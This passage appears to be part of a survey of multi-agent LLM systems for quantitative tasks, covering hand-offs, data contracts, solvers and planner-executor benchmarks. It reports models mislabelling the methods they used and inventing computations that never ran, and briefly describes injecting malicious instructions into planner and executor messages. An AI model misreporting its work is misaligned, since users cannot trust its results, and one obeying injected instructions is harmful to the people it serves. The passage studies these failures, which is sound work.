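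Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to calculate when a hand-off pays for itself. They treat a task as a chain of steps and measure the cost of each step as −ln(1 − ε), where ε is its chance of failure. A single model's cost per step rises as its context fills up. A fresh model starts with a short context but pays a fixed cost h at each hand-off, for whatever the message loses. Suppose the cost rises by λ for each token of context, each step adds k tokens, and each message is s tokens long. Handing over after every step is then better once the number of steps exceeds

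2(h + λs) / (λk)

With their illustrative values of h = 0.02, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, s = 300 and k = 400, the result is 21.5, so splitting does better from 22 steps onwards. If extra context does no harm, λ is zero and splitting never does better, which agrees with Tran and Kiela's conclusion for a model that uses its context perfectly.

Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on account ledgers, where a model had to update a balance after each transaction. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the model needed the history. In a single conversation, gpt-oss-20b got 2.7% of steps wrong while the context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% once it exceeded 36,000. In the divided system, a fresh copy of the model took over after every five transactions, starting from a short note with the balance and other open items. This system reached the correct final balance on 64% of ledgers with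 20 transactions, compared with 49% for the single conversation. With 50 transactions the figures were 18% and 4%, and with 100 they were 10% and zero.

The measured loss from a hand-off was small, about 0.036 nats per group of five transactions, and its uncertainty range includes zero. The model predicted that splitting would become the better choice at about ten transactions, but the shortest ledger tested had 20, so that threshold is unconfirmed. The successive agents were also equals rather than an orchestrator and a specialist, and an ordinary program would have kept the balance without error. A request like the column is only one paragraph long, so a hand-off would remove little context, and using a second model would need some other justification.

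### What a compressor preserves

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied systems that are closer to a pair. One model, the compressor, reads a long document and a question about it and writes a short summary. A second model, the predictor, answers the question from the summary. The compressor does part of an orchestrator's job by selecting what to pass on, but the predictor answers questions about a text rather than carrying out a domain calculation.

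To judge a summary without waiting for the final answer, He and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the document X and the summary Z:

Î(X;Z) = (1/NJ) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log p(zᵢⱼ | xᵢ) − log( (1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ | xₗ) ) ]

Here N is the number of documents, J is the number of summaries written for each, and p(z | x) is the probability that a language model assigns to summary z given document x. The first term measures how well a summary fits its own document, and the second measures how well it fits the documents on average. "The patient has received several treatments" would fit almost any medical record, so it scores close to zero. A summary with particular dates and doses fits one record far better than the rest, so it scores highly. In the experiments, every probability is also conditional on the question.

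The estimate cannot exceed log N. With 20 documents, the maximum is about 3.0 nats, and any compressor whose summaries clearly identify their sources will score about that. On a set of financial filings, compressors reached the maximum at only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The estimate measures how much a summary reveals about its source, not whether the summary is true, so a summary that consistently misreports a patient's dose could still score well.

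He and colleagues used five datasets: synthetic patient records (LongHealth), company filings (FinanceBench), scientific papers (QASPER), chatbot conversations (WildChat) and web pages (FineWeb). They measured accuracy on the first three. On the other two they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The compressors came from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families, and the predictors included GPT-4o and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

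On LongHealth, a Qwen-2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate and 4.6 times as concise as one with 1.5 billion, and it conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token. Because its summaries were shorter, each took only 1.3% more computation. Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and 1% on FinanceBench.

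Accuracy changed little whether the compressors were asked for three, six or nine sentences, so the larger models' advantage did not depend on the requested length. On FineWeb, higher mutual information in the summaries correlated with lower perplexity (r = −0.84).

The study also found that reading less worked better on LongHealth, where systems with compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored up to four percentage points higher than GPT-4o reading the full records alone. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the full records as with a compressed version, but GPT-4o did not. On FinanceBench, the best of these systems reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy, so compression hurt accuracy slightly more than it helped.

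When the compressor was at fault, its summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of cases, no answer in 33.3%, and only part of the necessary information in 30.4%. A predictor may detect a missing answer, but a fluent summary gives no sign that its answer is wrong. The experiments mainly used models without extended reasoning, and the compressor sent the predictor a single message. A newer predictor that can send questions back might correct more of these errors.

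### Free text and data contracts

A free-text hand-off can include anything, but the orchestrator chooses what to leave out. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Without Rules* that short summaries keep facts but drop the conditions attached to them. They wrote 36 scenarios, on topics such as scheduling and medical administration, in which some facts came with limits on their use ("for the coordinator only") or hedges ("not confirmed"). A judge model scored how well each item survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for intact.

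With no strict word cap, the limits and hedges scored between 0.88 and 0.95 on three models. With a cap of 25 words, they scored 0.69 on GPT-5-mini, 0.58 on DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.56 on Qwen3-32B, while the facts needed for the task stayed at 0.97 or above. The study is about privacy, but calculations have similar conditions. If a message keeps "mean load 1,000 kN" but drops "provisional, yearly maximum", the specialist gets a usable number and no sign that anything is missing.

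A data contract replaces free text with fixed, typed fields, and software rejects any message with a missing or malformed field. *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)* (2026) describes a system for writing business proposals that is close to a true pair. One Gemini agent studies a meeting transcript, researches the web and fills in an object in JSON, a standard text format for named fields. A second agent takes the inputs it needs from this object, calls a statistical model that predicts a price, and writes the proposal. The contract ensures that every field the second agent needs is present and has the right type.

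Contracts do not always produce better work than summaries. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compared ways for one coding agent to take over another's unfinished task, and free-text summaries were competitive in several conditions. The structured version was easier to inspect and reuse because it had a regular layout, with fields for what had changed, what evidence the first agent had seen, what remained uncertain, what to verify and what might need undoing. The uncertainty field also gives hedges a fixed place, which a short summary lacks. A full record of commands and results made the first prompt long, but it reduced total token use because the new agent did not have to repeat tests.

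A contract preserves only the kinds of information its designer anticipated. The column's specification has no field for the period that the load refers to, so the hand-off omits that fact even if the user states it. A free-text field for other conditions would help, and so would letting the specialist ask for missing information.

Chu and Shen used a lookup task to measure how much it helps to ask before information is sent. One agent has a table of yes-or-no entries, and the other has a question about one of them. With 64 entries, a table holder that hasn't received the question must send all 64 bits to be sure of answering it. If the other agent asks first, six bits identify the entry and one bit answers. With messages limited to 64 tokens, asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, compared with 74 when the table holder sent what it could in advance. The advantage disappeared when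 a compact code let the whole table fit into the message. A specialist that can identify the facts its method needs is in a similar position to the agent with the question.

### Five contracts in a structural reliability system

The system that analysed the steel column is the most fully documented example of data contracts in a quantitative task. Jeon and colleagues defined five. The Problem Analyst agent writes the specification, the Planner chooses a category of method, the Code Engineer writes the script, the Runner (an ordinary program) reports the numbers, and the Result Interpreter explains them. The last column of the table gives examples of errors that would still satisfy each format.

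| Contract | Required contents | What fails the check | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProblemSpec | Variables with their distributions, means and standard deviations; the failure formula; any correlations | A missing variable, an inconsistent distribution or an ill-formed formula | A normal load instead of a Gumbel load |
| AnalysisPlan | One of three categories of method | Any other entry | A category that doesn't suit the problem |
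| GeneratedCode | A Python script that calls the solver library | A reply without a script in the required form | A script with the wrong inputs |
| ExecutionResult | β and P_f, or details of an error | Output without two readable numbers, which the Runner reports as a failure | Readable but inaccurate numbers |
| EngineeringInterpretation | A summary, a reliability level, a comparison with the target, and caveats | A missing part | A comparison with the wrong target |

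In the evaluation, the software prompted a model up to twice to correct a malformed reply. Later agents never revised what earlier ones produced, and only the user could redirect the process, so the Planner could not return a suspicious specification to the Problem Analyst.

The system can pause for missing information, for the choice of method category, and at two more points. If the choice is the "Advanced" category, which contains several sampling methods for rare failures, the user picks one of them. After a first-order analysis, the system offers a single refinement with a more accurate method. At each point the user can ask for an explanation before deciding.

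Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned only the Planner, because its decision is hard to make in advance. The best method depends on how rare failure is and how sharply the boundary between safe and failed states curves, and neither is known until someone has done the analysis. To label the training examples, they solved each one with every available method and applied a fixed rule. If β exceeded 3.5, the label was Advanced. Otherwise, the label was first-order if the first-order method's β was within 5% of the Monte Carlo value, and Monte Carlo if not. The Planner learned to predict the label from the specification alone.

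On 20 new problems, the fine-tuned Planner matched the rule 13 times. The same model without fine-tuning matched it 8 times, and the larger model used for the other agents matched it 10 times. Both untuned models chose first-order methods for almost everything, although their prompt contained the rule. With so few problems, the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.125 and p = 0.375). But the choice of method had large effects on individual results. With the untuned Planner, the failure probability was wrong by 311% for a slope and by 319% for a structure with 30 variables.

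Jeon and colleagues tested the whole system on the same 20 problems. The problems covered 11 types of distribution, had between 2 and 30 variables, and included both common and very rare failures. For comparison, they also gave each problem to Gemma 4 26B without tools or code.

| | Whole system | Gemma 4 26B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median relative error in P_f | 3.8% | 76.6% |
| Problems with an error above 20% | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
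| Problems with an error above 50% | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The system completed all 20 analyses, and in 17 of them its β was within 0.1 of the reference value. The unaided model made its worst errors on rare failures, in one case underestimating the failure probability by a factor of more than 10,000.

This is strong evidence for running a solver, but weak evidence for dividing the work between agents. The single model had no solver, and nobody tested one model that could write and run the same scripts. The system and the reference calculations also shared a random seed, the number that fixes which random values a program draws. Where both used Monte Carlo simulation, the shared seed may have made their results agree more closely than independent calculations would. The benchmark did not test the offer of a refinement, so it is unclear how often that step would correct a poor first estimate.

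### Well-formed but wrong

All 20 analyses satisfied the contracts, including the two worst. One was the bridge girder described earlier, and the other was an offshore platform with ten variables, for which the system reported about an eighth of the true failure probability. In both cases the Planner had entered a first-order category, which is a permitted value. The script ran, the Runner found two numbers, and the Result Interpreter received all its required inputs. A variable missing from the specification would have stopped the software at the first contract.

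Studies of structured output in single models find the same gap between form and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that models that followed the required format more than 97% of the time still got between 17% and 31% of individual values wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that take food orders. Enforcing the format gave every order from Gemma-2-2B a valid format, but only 2.0% of its orders were right. In one order, the model accepted a dish it should have rejected because of an allergy. The strongest model tested, GPT-OSS 120B, was right 81.3% of the time with the format enforced and 83.0% without.

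*The Constraint Tax* (2026) proposes measuring this problem with the wrong-valid-schema rate, the share of outputs that satisfy the format but fail the task. For the food orders with the format enforced, the rate would be 18.7% for the strongest model and 98% for Gemma-2-2B. Both models would score 100% if a developer reported only how many messages pass the contract.

Enforcing a format helps when a model can produce the right answer but formats it incorrectly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on tool calls. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct ones from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement did not change their accuracy.

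To test the effect of a wrong value, Wang and colleagues replaced the free-text limits in their hand-offs with a typed field listing who could see each fact. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B disclosed nothing improperly in 48 trials each. When the researchers inverted the lists but kept the format, GPT-5-mini disclosed protected facts in 44 trials and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 38, about as often as with no limits.

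A hand-off can also pass an error along unchanged. In Anchan and Sen's ledgers, the notes between agents almost always copied the current balance correctly, whether or not that balance was right. Most of the later agents' arithmetic was sound, but a wrong balance led to wrong fees when a transaction charged a percentage of it. Late in the longer ledgers, the agents got three of 55 such fees wrong when the preceding balance was correct, and 283 of 340 when it was not.

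Developers can catch some wrong values by asking for the same fact in two forms. Suppose a contract has fields for both the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation of the column's load. If the orchestrator enters 0.20 in both, software can divide the standard deviation by the mean of 1,000 kN, obtain 0.0002 and reject the message. This works only if the orchestrator fills in the fields separately. If it calculates one from the other, the two will agree even when both are wrong.

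Repeated fields would not reveal that a normal distribution had replaced the Gumbel distribution in the user's request. The orchestrator could make this error detectable by attaching the user's original words to the specification. For a one-paragraph request, this adds little to the specialist's context, and in terms of the inequality, nothing in the request is lost. In Jeon and colleagues' system, the Planner works from the specification alone, so if the Problem Analyst recorded the Gumbel load as normal, the Planner could not detect the change.

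## How the specialist produces the numbers

Even if the specialist receives the steel column's specification intact, including the Gumbel load and the factor of 1000, it still has to compute the failure probability. It can write out the calculation in text, write a program for a computer to run, or choose an existing solver and fill in its inputs.

### Text, code and ready-made solvers

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failures | Same number on a rerun? |
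|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in text | The specification | Written working and a number | Skipped steps, lost signs, arithmetic slips | Not reliably |
| Writing code | The specification, sometimes with formulas or instructions for a code library | A program, which a computer runs to get the number | A wrong formula or unit, or a program that does not run | Yes for a saved program with the same inputs, software and random seed, but not always for a newly written one |
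| Calling a validated solver | The specification and descriptions of the available solvers | The solver's name and inputs, from which it computes the number | The wrong solver, wrong inputs, or no suitable solver | Yes, if the inputs are the same |

When a model answers in text, its final number need not follow from the formula it wrote. In one problem from Ran and colleagues, the answer needed a minus sign to show that water vapour flows from moist air to drier air. Six model configurations each tried the problem three times. Six of the 18 text answers included the sign, compared with 14 of the 18 programs, although models that omitted it had often written the law correctly. In a program, the line containing the formula usually computes the answer, so there are fewer chances to drop a sign.

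Rerunning a saved program should repeat its result, but asking the model to write a new program may not. Using code but not extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 91.5% of Ran and colleagues' 436 problems in at least one of three runs, but only 69.5% in all three.

A validated solver is a function that has already been written and tested. The specialist can still fail to use it or misreport its result. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a benchmark of medical calculations, found that models tended not to use tools for arithmetic. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, has a category for cases in which a tool returned the correct value and the model submitted a different one. The solver may also be wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of MedCalc-Bench, documents more than 20 errors in that benchmark's official calculators, including wrong coefficients and typing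 mistakes that silently set parts of a score to zero.

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on a corrected version of that benchmark, which has 1,100 patient cases for 55 clinical calculators. The paper tested two older models, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and a library of 22 hand-written calculators that covers 440 of the cases. For the results below, every method received the correct patient values, and the models also received the formula.

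| Method | 7B, covered cases | 7B, all cases | 32B, covered cases | 32B, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Code | 84.2% | 75.3% | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| Library | 100% | 40.0% | 100% | 40.0% |

The larger model gained seven percentage points from writing code. The smaller model gained three, which could be due to chance, but code also changed how it failed. It gave wrong answers in 28.0% of cases with text and 18.0% with code, while another 6.7% of its programs gave no valid answer, which is easier to notice than a wrong one.

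The library made no errors on the cases it covered and gave no answer for the rest. Using the library where possible and code elsewhere gave an accuracy of 81.6% with the smaller model and 91.1% with the larger one, higher than any single method achieved. These figures depend on correct inputs. When the models had to recall the formula and extract the patient's values themselves, accuracy with code fell to 28.0% and 44.7%.

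A specialist can also write a solver once and reuse it. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with two models on the same 1,100 cases. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each calculator, wrote a Python tool, tested it on eight examples and repaired it up to four times. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B then extracted the values from each patient's notes, and the saved tool calculated the result. This is close to an orchestrator and specialist pair, except that the specialist does its work in advance. The system was right in 86.7% of cases, compared with 73.3% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tools without looking up the rules or repairing them.

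One of the tools searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. For one patient, it gave an equivalent dexamethasone dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The tool would give 4.89 mg every time it was rerun, so checking repeatability would not reveal the error.

### Choosing, stating and computing an answer

In their study of atmospheric science, Ran and colleagues compared three answer formats: choosing one of four options, stating a number in text, and returning a Python function for the researchers' software to run. In the last two formats, an answer counted as correct if every requested quantity was within 5% of the reference value.

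They tested multiple choice on 670 questions from an existing benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option for 94.5% of them. With the options hidden, its programs were right for 60.0%. Guessing explains part of this gap, so Ran and colleagues corrected the multiple-choice score p with

(p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

which gives random guessing a score of zero. They also widened the tolerance for the programs to 20% and removed 190 questions with doubtful answer keys. For the three models they could test this way, gaps of 12 to 27 percentage points remained. The models' responses suggest why. Some calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. A specialist in a working system has no options to rescue it, so multiple-choice scores are poor evidence of how well it will calculate.

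The other comparison used their own 436 textbook problems. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Code | Text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash with reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B with reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| ClimateGPT-70B | 3.1% | 4.1% |
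| ClimateGPT-13B | 0.8% | 3.7% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice between code and text. Scores were lowest in fields such as cloud physics, which have more problems that need iteration or several results. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a benchmark on heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.8 on the easiest level and 58.4 on the hardest, which needs iterative or coupled solutions.

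Some programs failed for reasons unrelated to the science. When prompted to return only code, without reasoning first, Qwen-3.5-9B fell from 63.4% to 52.7% accuracy. It often omitted default input values that the format required, so the software could not run functions whose physics was correct. A small specialist can fail to meet a data contract in the same way.

### Traps and computations that never ran

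Ran and colleagues wrote 67 trap problems to test whether models check that a familiar method applies. Each changes one detail of an ordinary problem so that the usual method gives a specific wrong answer.

One trap asks for the typical speed of rising air in a heated layer of the atmosphere:

w = (g · F · z / T)^(1/3)

Here g is gravitational acceleration, z is the depth of the layer, T is its temperature and F is the heat flux at the surface. The trap instead gives the average flux over the layer and states that the flux falls steadily from its surface value to zero at the top, so the surface flux is twice the average. Using the average gives 2.80 metres per second, while the correct answer is 3.53. In one run, GPT-5.5 labelled the number as a layer average in a code comment and then used it as the surface flux. The program ran normally, so the error was silent, but anyone reading the code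 could find it.

Ran and colleagues measured how often each model failed a trap after solving the original problem. The failure rate was 3% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning and 36% for Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning. The hardest traps pushed an approximation outside its valid range, and models solved only 42% of those. The failure rate for the strongest models is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it.

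Models also misreported which method they had used. One problem about an odour drifting from a chimney required the Turner dispersion coefficients. In 23 text answers, the models used the Briggs coefficients instead. They labelled them as Turner's in 21 of those answers, so an auditor who read only the stated method would miss the substitution. Most of the answers gave a distance of about 0.47 km instead of 0.54 km.

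In the most serious cases, a model reported a computation that had never taken place. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten such responses, eight from the two ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none from the leading models, but they searched only for certain phrases in the final responses, so ten is a minimum. In one case, ClimateGPT-70B added an invented test session to its program, with a result of 1,500,000. The program returned the correct answer, 0.000005, when the researchers' software ran it, but a system that took its number from the model's text would have reported 1,500,000.

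### Calculation and policy in one system

*CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about fixed deposits, which are savings that earn a set interest rate for a set term. Language-model agents classify the question, extract the details, plan the calculation and word the reply. Python programs look up the rate, count the days and calculate the interest. One model, Llama-Scout-17B, fills all the agent roles, so the system is a chain of roles rather than a pair of models.

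| Questions | CIFQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation (101) | 95.54% | 83.66% | 70.30% | 45.05% |
| Policy (25) | 72.00% | 100% | 92.00% | 88.00% |
| All (126) | 90.87% | 86.90% | 74.60% | 53.57% |

The general models received the formulas and the rate tables. The paper is inconsistent about whether they could also use tools. One passage mentions tool access in their chat products, but another describes direct answers without external computation. CIFQA's lead on calculation may therefore come partly from having a solver when the general models did not. CIFQA came last on policy questions, which depend on interpreting rules.

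Much of the system's financial expertise is in its programs. When Parekh and colleagues switched off the code that handles interest periods across year boundaries and leap years, accuracy on the 25 affected questions fell to 48%. The choice of language model also mattered. Switching to Llama-8B with the same programs lowered accuracy on calculation questions to 68.81%.

Parekh and colleagues warn that errors in extraction and routing can affect later steps. Suppose a bank pays 6.5% on deposits of less than a year and 7% on longer ones. If the extractor records a 12-month deposit as 11 months, the program will calculate the interest exactly, but at the wrong rate and for the wrong term. In the tests, the router misclassified only one calculation question. Most of its errors were on policy questions, where it is less clear whether an answer needs a calculation or a rule.

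### Accepting a result only if it passes

*SMEFT-Pheno-Agent* (Guo, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a system for studying how particle colliders could reveal the effects of undiscovered physics. It pairs one language-model agent with established physics programs rather than a second language model, and applies validation rules between the solver and the next step.

The work has 12 phases. After the user confirms the study, the software locks the physical settings and the number of simulated collisions, so the model cannot cut the simulation short to save time. Each phase must produce an artifact, a file or set of files such as simulated events or a table of results. The system accepts the numbers and allows the next phase to start only if the artifact satisfies the phase's validation rules. If a simulation fails or a fitted curve has no usable solution, the system records a technical failure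 instead of filling the gap with a default value.

For the steel column, a similar rule could require the specialist's files to contain both the failure probability P_f and the reliability index β, and check that β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f). This would stop a run with a missing or inconsistent result. A run with the wrong load distribution would still pass, because its two numbers would satisfy the equation.

The collider system has the same limitation. In a demonstration, it estimated how tightly an experiment could limit the strength of a possible new interaction. Four machine-learning methods for separating signal from background gave ranges between 2.48 and 4.65 thousandths wide, in the units of that strength. Following a preset rule, the system chose the narrowest. All four ranges came from working software, so the choice of method alone changed the width by a factor of almost two. Guo and colleagues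 say the final audit confirms that the system carried out the declared study, not that its physical assumptions or statistical methods are valid. They do not measure how many errors the rules catch.

### What domain training adds

A specialist can get its expertise from training, from instructions in its prompt or from its tools. The case against special training is strongest for factual knowledge. Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, tested 37 models, ten of them trained for medicine, on nearly 11,000 questions from Italian medical examinations. The general-purpose GPT-4o did best, with 91.3% correct. Model size mattered most, and medical training gave no clear advantage, even when three medical versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were compared with the original.

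These results have limited relevance to calculation. The models date from August 2024 or earlier, and the multiple-choice questions mostly test recall. None of the medical models had more than 70 billion parameters, while the best general models were probably much larger. Buonocore and colleagues suggest that small specialist models may still be useful when a general model directs them.

Training a model on a domain doesn't ensure that it can write working code for calculations. ClimateGPT's two versions were trained on climate material, but in 53% and 70% of their failures with code, they never produced a program that ran and returned an answer. Ran and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to the weak models on which ClimateGPT was built. Further training may also damage an existing skill. According to Medmarks, the medical model Baichuan M3 appears to have lost its base model's ability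 to call tools.

More recent training has produced better results. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on materials science. Its score on 330 problems from current research rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, about the same as GPT-6-Astra, the best general model they tested, which scored 53.7%. The problems are multiple choice and mainly about the outcomes of experiments, so they test judgement more than calculation. Chen and colleagues also used the benchmark to guide the training, which may have favoured their model.

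For calculation itself, Zhong and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they removed one part of their system at a time:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with tools | 86.73% |
| Original Qwen3-8B with tools | 83.73% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B without tools | 69.46% |

Fine-tuning added three points and the tools added 17. The small model only had to fill in a known list of fields, and fine-tuning helped with conventions such as how to record missing data. The small model did part of an orchestrator's work, while the large general model acted as the specialist and wrote the solver.

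Other small tuned models have done well at similarly narrow jobs. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, 3-billion-parameter models chose and called tools about as well as 7-billion-parameter versions. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a tuned 350-million-parameter model beat several larger ones, though the larger ones are now old. Jeon and colleagues' fine-tuned Planner also fits this pattern, since it only had to choose among three categories of method.

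Some claims for specialists have not been tested against a general model fine-tuned on the same examples. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes a small model trained only on the analysis of mechanical shafts but does not make this comparison. Its results therefore can't show whether the narrow training helped or the examples alone would have been enough.

Expert instructions can sometimes replace training. In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3 70B without fine-tuning to write programs that analyse building frames. On its own, the model failed all ten attempts at each of 20 problems. When they split the work among five agents and added expert rules and a code template, it succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on most of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged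 37% and GPT-4o scored zero, but neither received the rules or the template.

### The case for leaving out the second model

If a solver does the arithmetic, a second language model may be unnecessary, because one model could write the specification, call the solver and explain the result. Zhong and colleagues cite a separate evaluation that supports this objection, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone with Python, scored 86.24% on the same medical benchmark. Their two-model system scored 86.73%, and they say the difference does not establish a statistically significant advantage.

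The usual reply, which the evidence supports, is that a solver neither chooses the method nor interprets the result. When Jeon and colleagues' system chose a poor method for the bridge girder, the solver worked as intended. The programs that fell into Ran and colleagues' traps also ran normally. CIFQA looks up interest rates exactly, yet it answered only 58% of the questions about patterns across the rate table, fewer than any of the three general models.

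One model could do both jobs, so adding a second is justified only if dividing the work improves it. Geng and colleagues tested this kind of division on three frames. One agent worked out the frame's geometry and another turned it into code, and the system succeeded in all 30 attempts. When a single agent did both with the same rules and template, it failed every time. Its programs ran, but they left out points where the frame's members should have joined.

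This is strong evidence that the division helped that model on that task. Both agents used Llama-3.3 70B, so the gain did not come from adding a different model. The geometry agent also built the frame one storey at a time, which may account for much of the improvement. Because the rules are short and explicit, an ordinary program could probably have applied them without either agent.

Using two different models can also have benefits besides accuracy. In Zhong and colleagues' system, GPT-5.5 built all 55 calculators in 147 calls. After that, the small model and the saved tools handled each patient in about 2.6 seconds on two graphics processors, so a hospital could run that part locally and keep patient notes on site.

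## Which of the two models limits the result

A developer who splits a task between two models has to decide which one to give the larger budget. A stronger orchestrator should write fewer wrong specifications, and a stronger specialist should make fewer mistakes in carrying out correct ones. Which improvement helps more depends on which kind of error causes more of the failures.

### Multiplying two probabilities

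Let s be the probability that the specification is right, and k the probability that the calculation is right given a right specification. If a wrong specification never leads to a right answer, the pair succeeds with probability

P = s · k

With s = 0.93 and k = 0.95, P is about 0.88. Out of 1,000 requests, about 70 fail at the specification and about 47 at the calculation. A perfect specialist would raise P only to 0.93, because it would still be given the wrong problem about 70 times.

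Raising s by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to P, while raising k by one point adds 0.93, so improving the weaker factor helps slightly more. The difference is larger when s and k are further apart. In Ocampo Osorio and colleagues' medical tests, the larger model's code was right in 90.5% of cases with the correct inputs supplied and in 44.7% without them. If no wrong input led to a right answer, s was about 0.447 / 0.905, or 0.49. Raising s by one point would then add about 0.9 points to P, while raising k by one point would add only about 0.5. One model did both jobs in that study, but a developer can measure a pair the same way, by running the specialist on correct specifications and comparing its accuracy with the whole system's.

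The product leaves out recovery. Two errors may cancel, or the specialist may notice that something is wrong and fix it. If c is the probability of a right answer from a wrong specification, then

P = s · k + (1 − s) · c

Raising s by one point now adds k − c points. If c were 0.5, that would be 0.45 points, less than half of what a one-point increase in k adds. The orchestrator's mistakes therefore matter less when the specialist can repair more of them.

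### Swapping one model at a time

The most direct way to compare the two roles is to replace one model and keep the other. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with planner-executor pairs on 84 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work, such as paying a bill described in a file. The planner writes numbered steps, each with a tool and its inputs, and the executor calls the tools. These are true pairs, although the tasks involve little calculation. The table shows average success over five runs for three sets of models. In each set, A is the first model named and B is the second.

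| Models A and B | A plans, A executes | A plans, B executes | B plans, A executes | B plans, B executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

Replacing the planner in a pair of GPT-5-mini models with GPT-5-nano lowered the score by 21.5 points, while replacing the executor did not measurably lower it. With the Gemini models, the weaker planner lowered the score by 30.6 points and the weaker executor by 23.5. The DeepSeek pairs all scored within four points of each other. Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner hurts performance more than a weak executor, which fits the GPT-5 and Gemini results but not the DeepSeek results. A more expensive planner doesn't always help. Claude Opus 4.1 planning for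 Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.6%, compared with 84.9% when Sonnet 4 did both jobs.

The executor's instructions help explain why planning mattered so much. It had to carry out the steps exactly in the given order, without skipping any, so it had little freedom to correct a bad plan. Most corrections had to come from the planner, which could see the results and plan again. In a version of the test with more rounds, GPT-5 planning for GPT-5-mini succeeded on 69.5% of tasks when neither model remembered earlier steps, and on 86.6% when only the planner did. Giving the executor a memory as well did not raise the success rate.

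Dong and colleagues also planted malicious instructions at different points, which works like a deliberate specification error. With GPT-5-mini planning for GPT-5-nano, harmful instructions succeeded in 82.0% of attempts when they reached the planner first, and in 60.6% when they entered with the message to the executor. The gap was much smaller in the Gemini system, at 88.6% against 85.4%.

The four combinations in each row also test the product s · k. If each model contributed a fixed factor, the success rate with B in both roles would equal the product of the two mixed rates divided by the rate with A in both. This predicts 49.8% for the GPT models and 21.4% for the Gemini models, but the measured rates were about eight points higher. The results vary enough between runs that chance could account for part of the difference. The weak planner and the weak executor may also fail on the same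 hard tasks, and the product counts those failures twice.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026) found much smaller differences between planners. Models played the board game Risk, in which players use troops to conquer territories. The first player to control 65% of the territories won, and a model had 90 seconds to plan each turn and 90 seconds to carry it out. In the first 32 games, each of four models planned and executed its own moves. In another 32, each player had a different planner, but Gemini 3 Flash executed everyone's moves.

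| Planner | Wins when it also executed | Wins with Gemini 3 Flash executing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.5) | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

If the players were equally strong, the first set of results would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.000015), but the second would not be unusual (p ≈ 0.82). Ekne concludes that much of the original spread came from the behaviour of the whole system rather than from planning alone.

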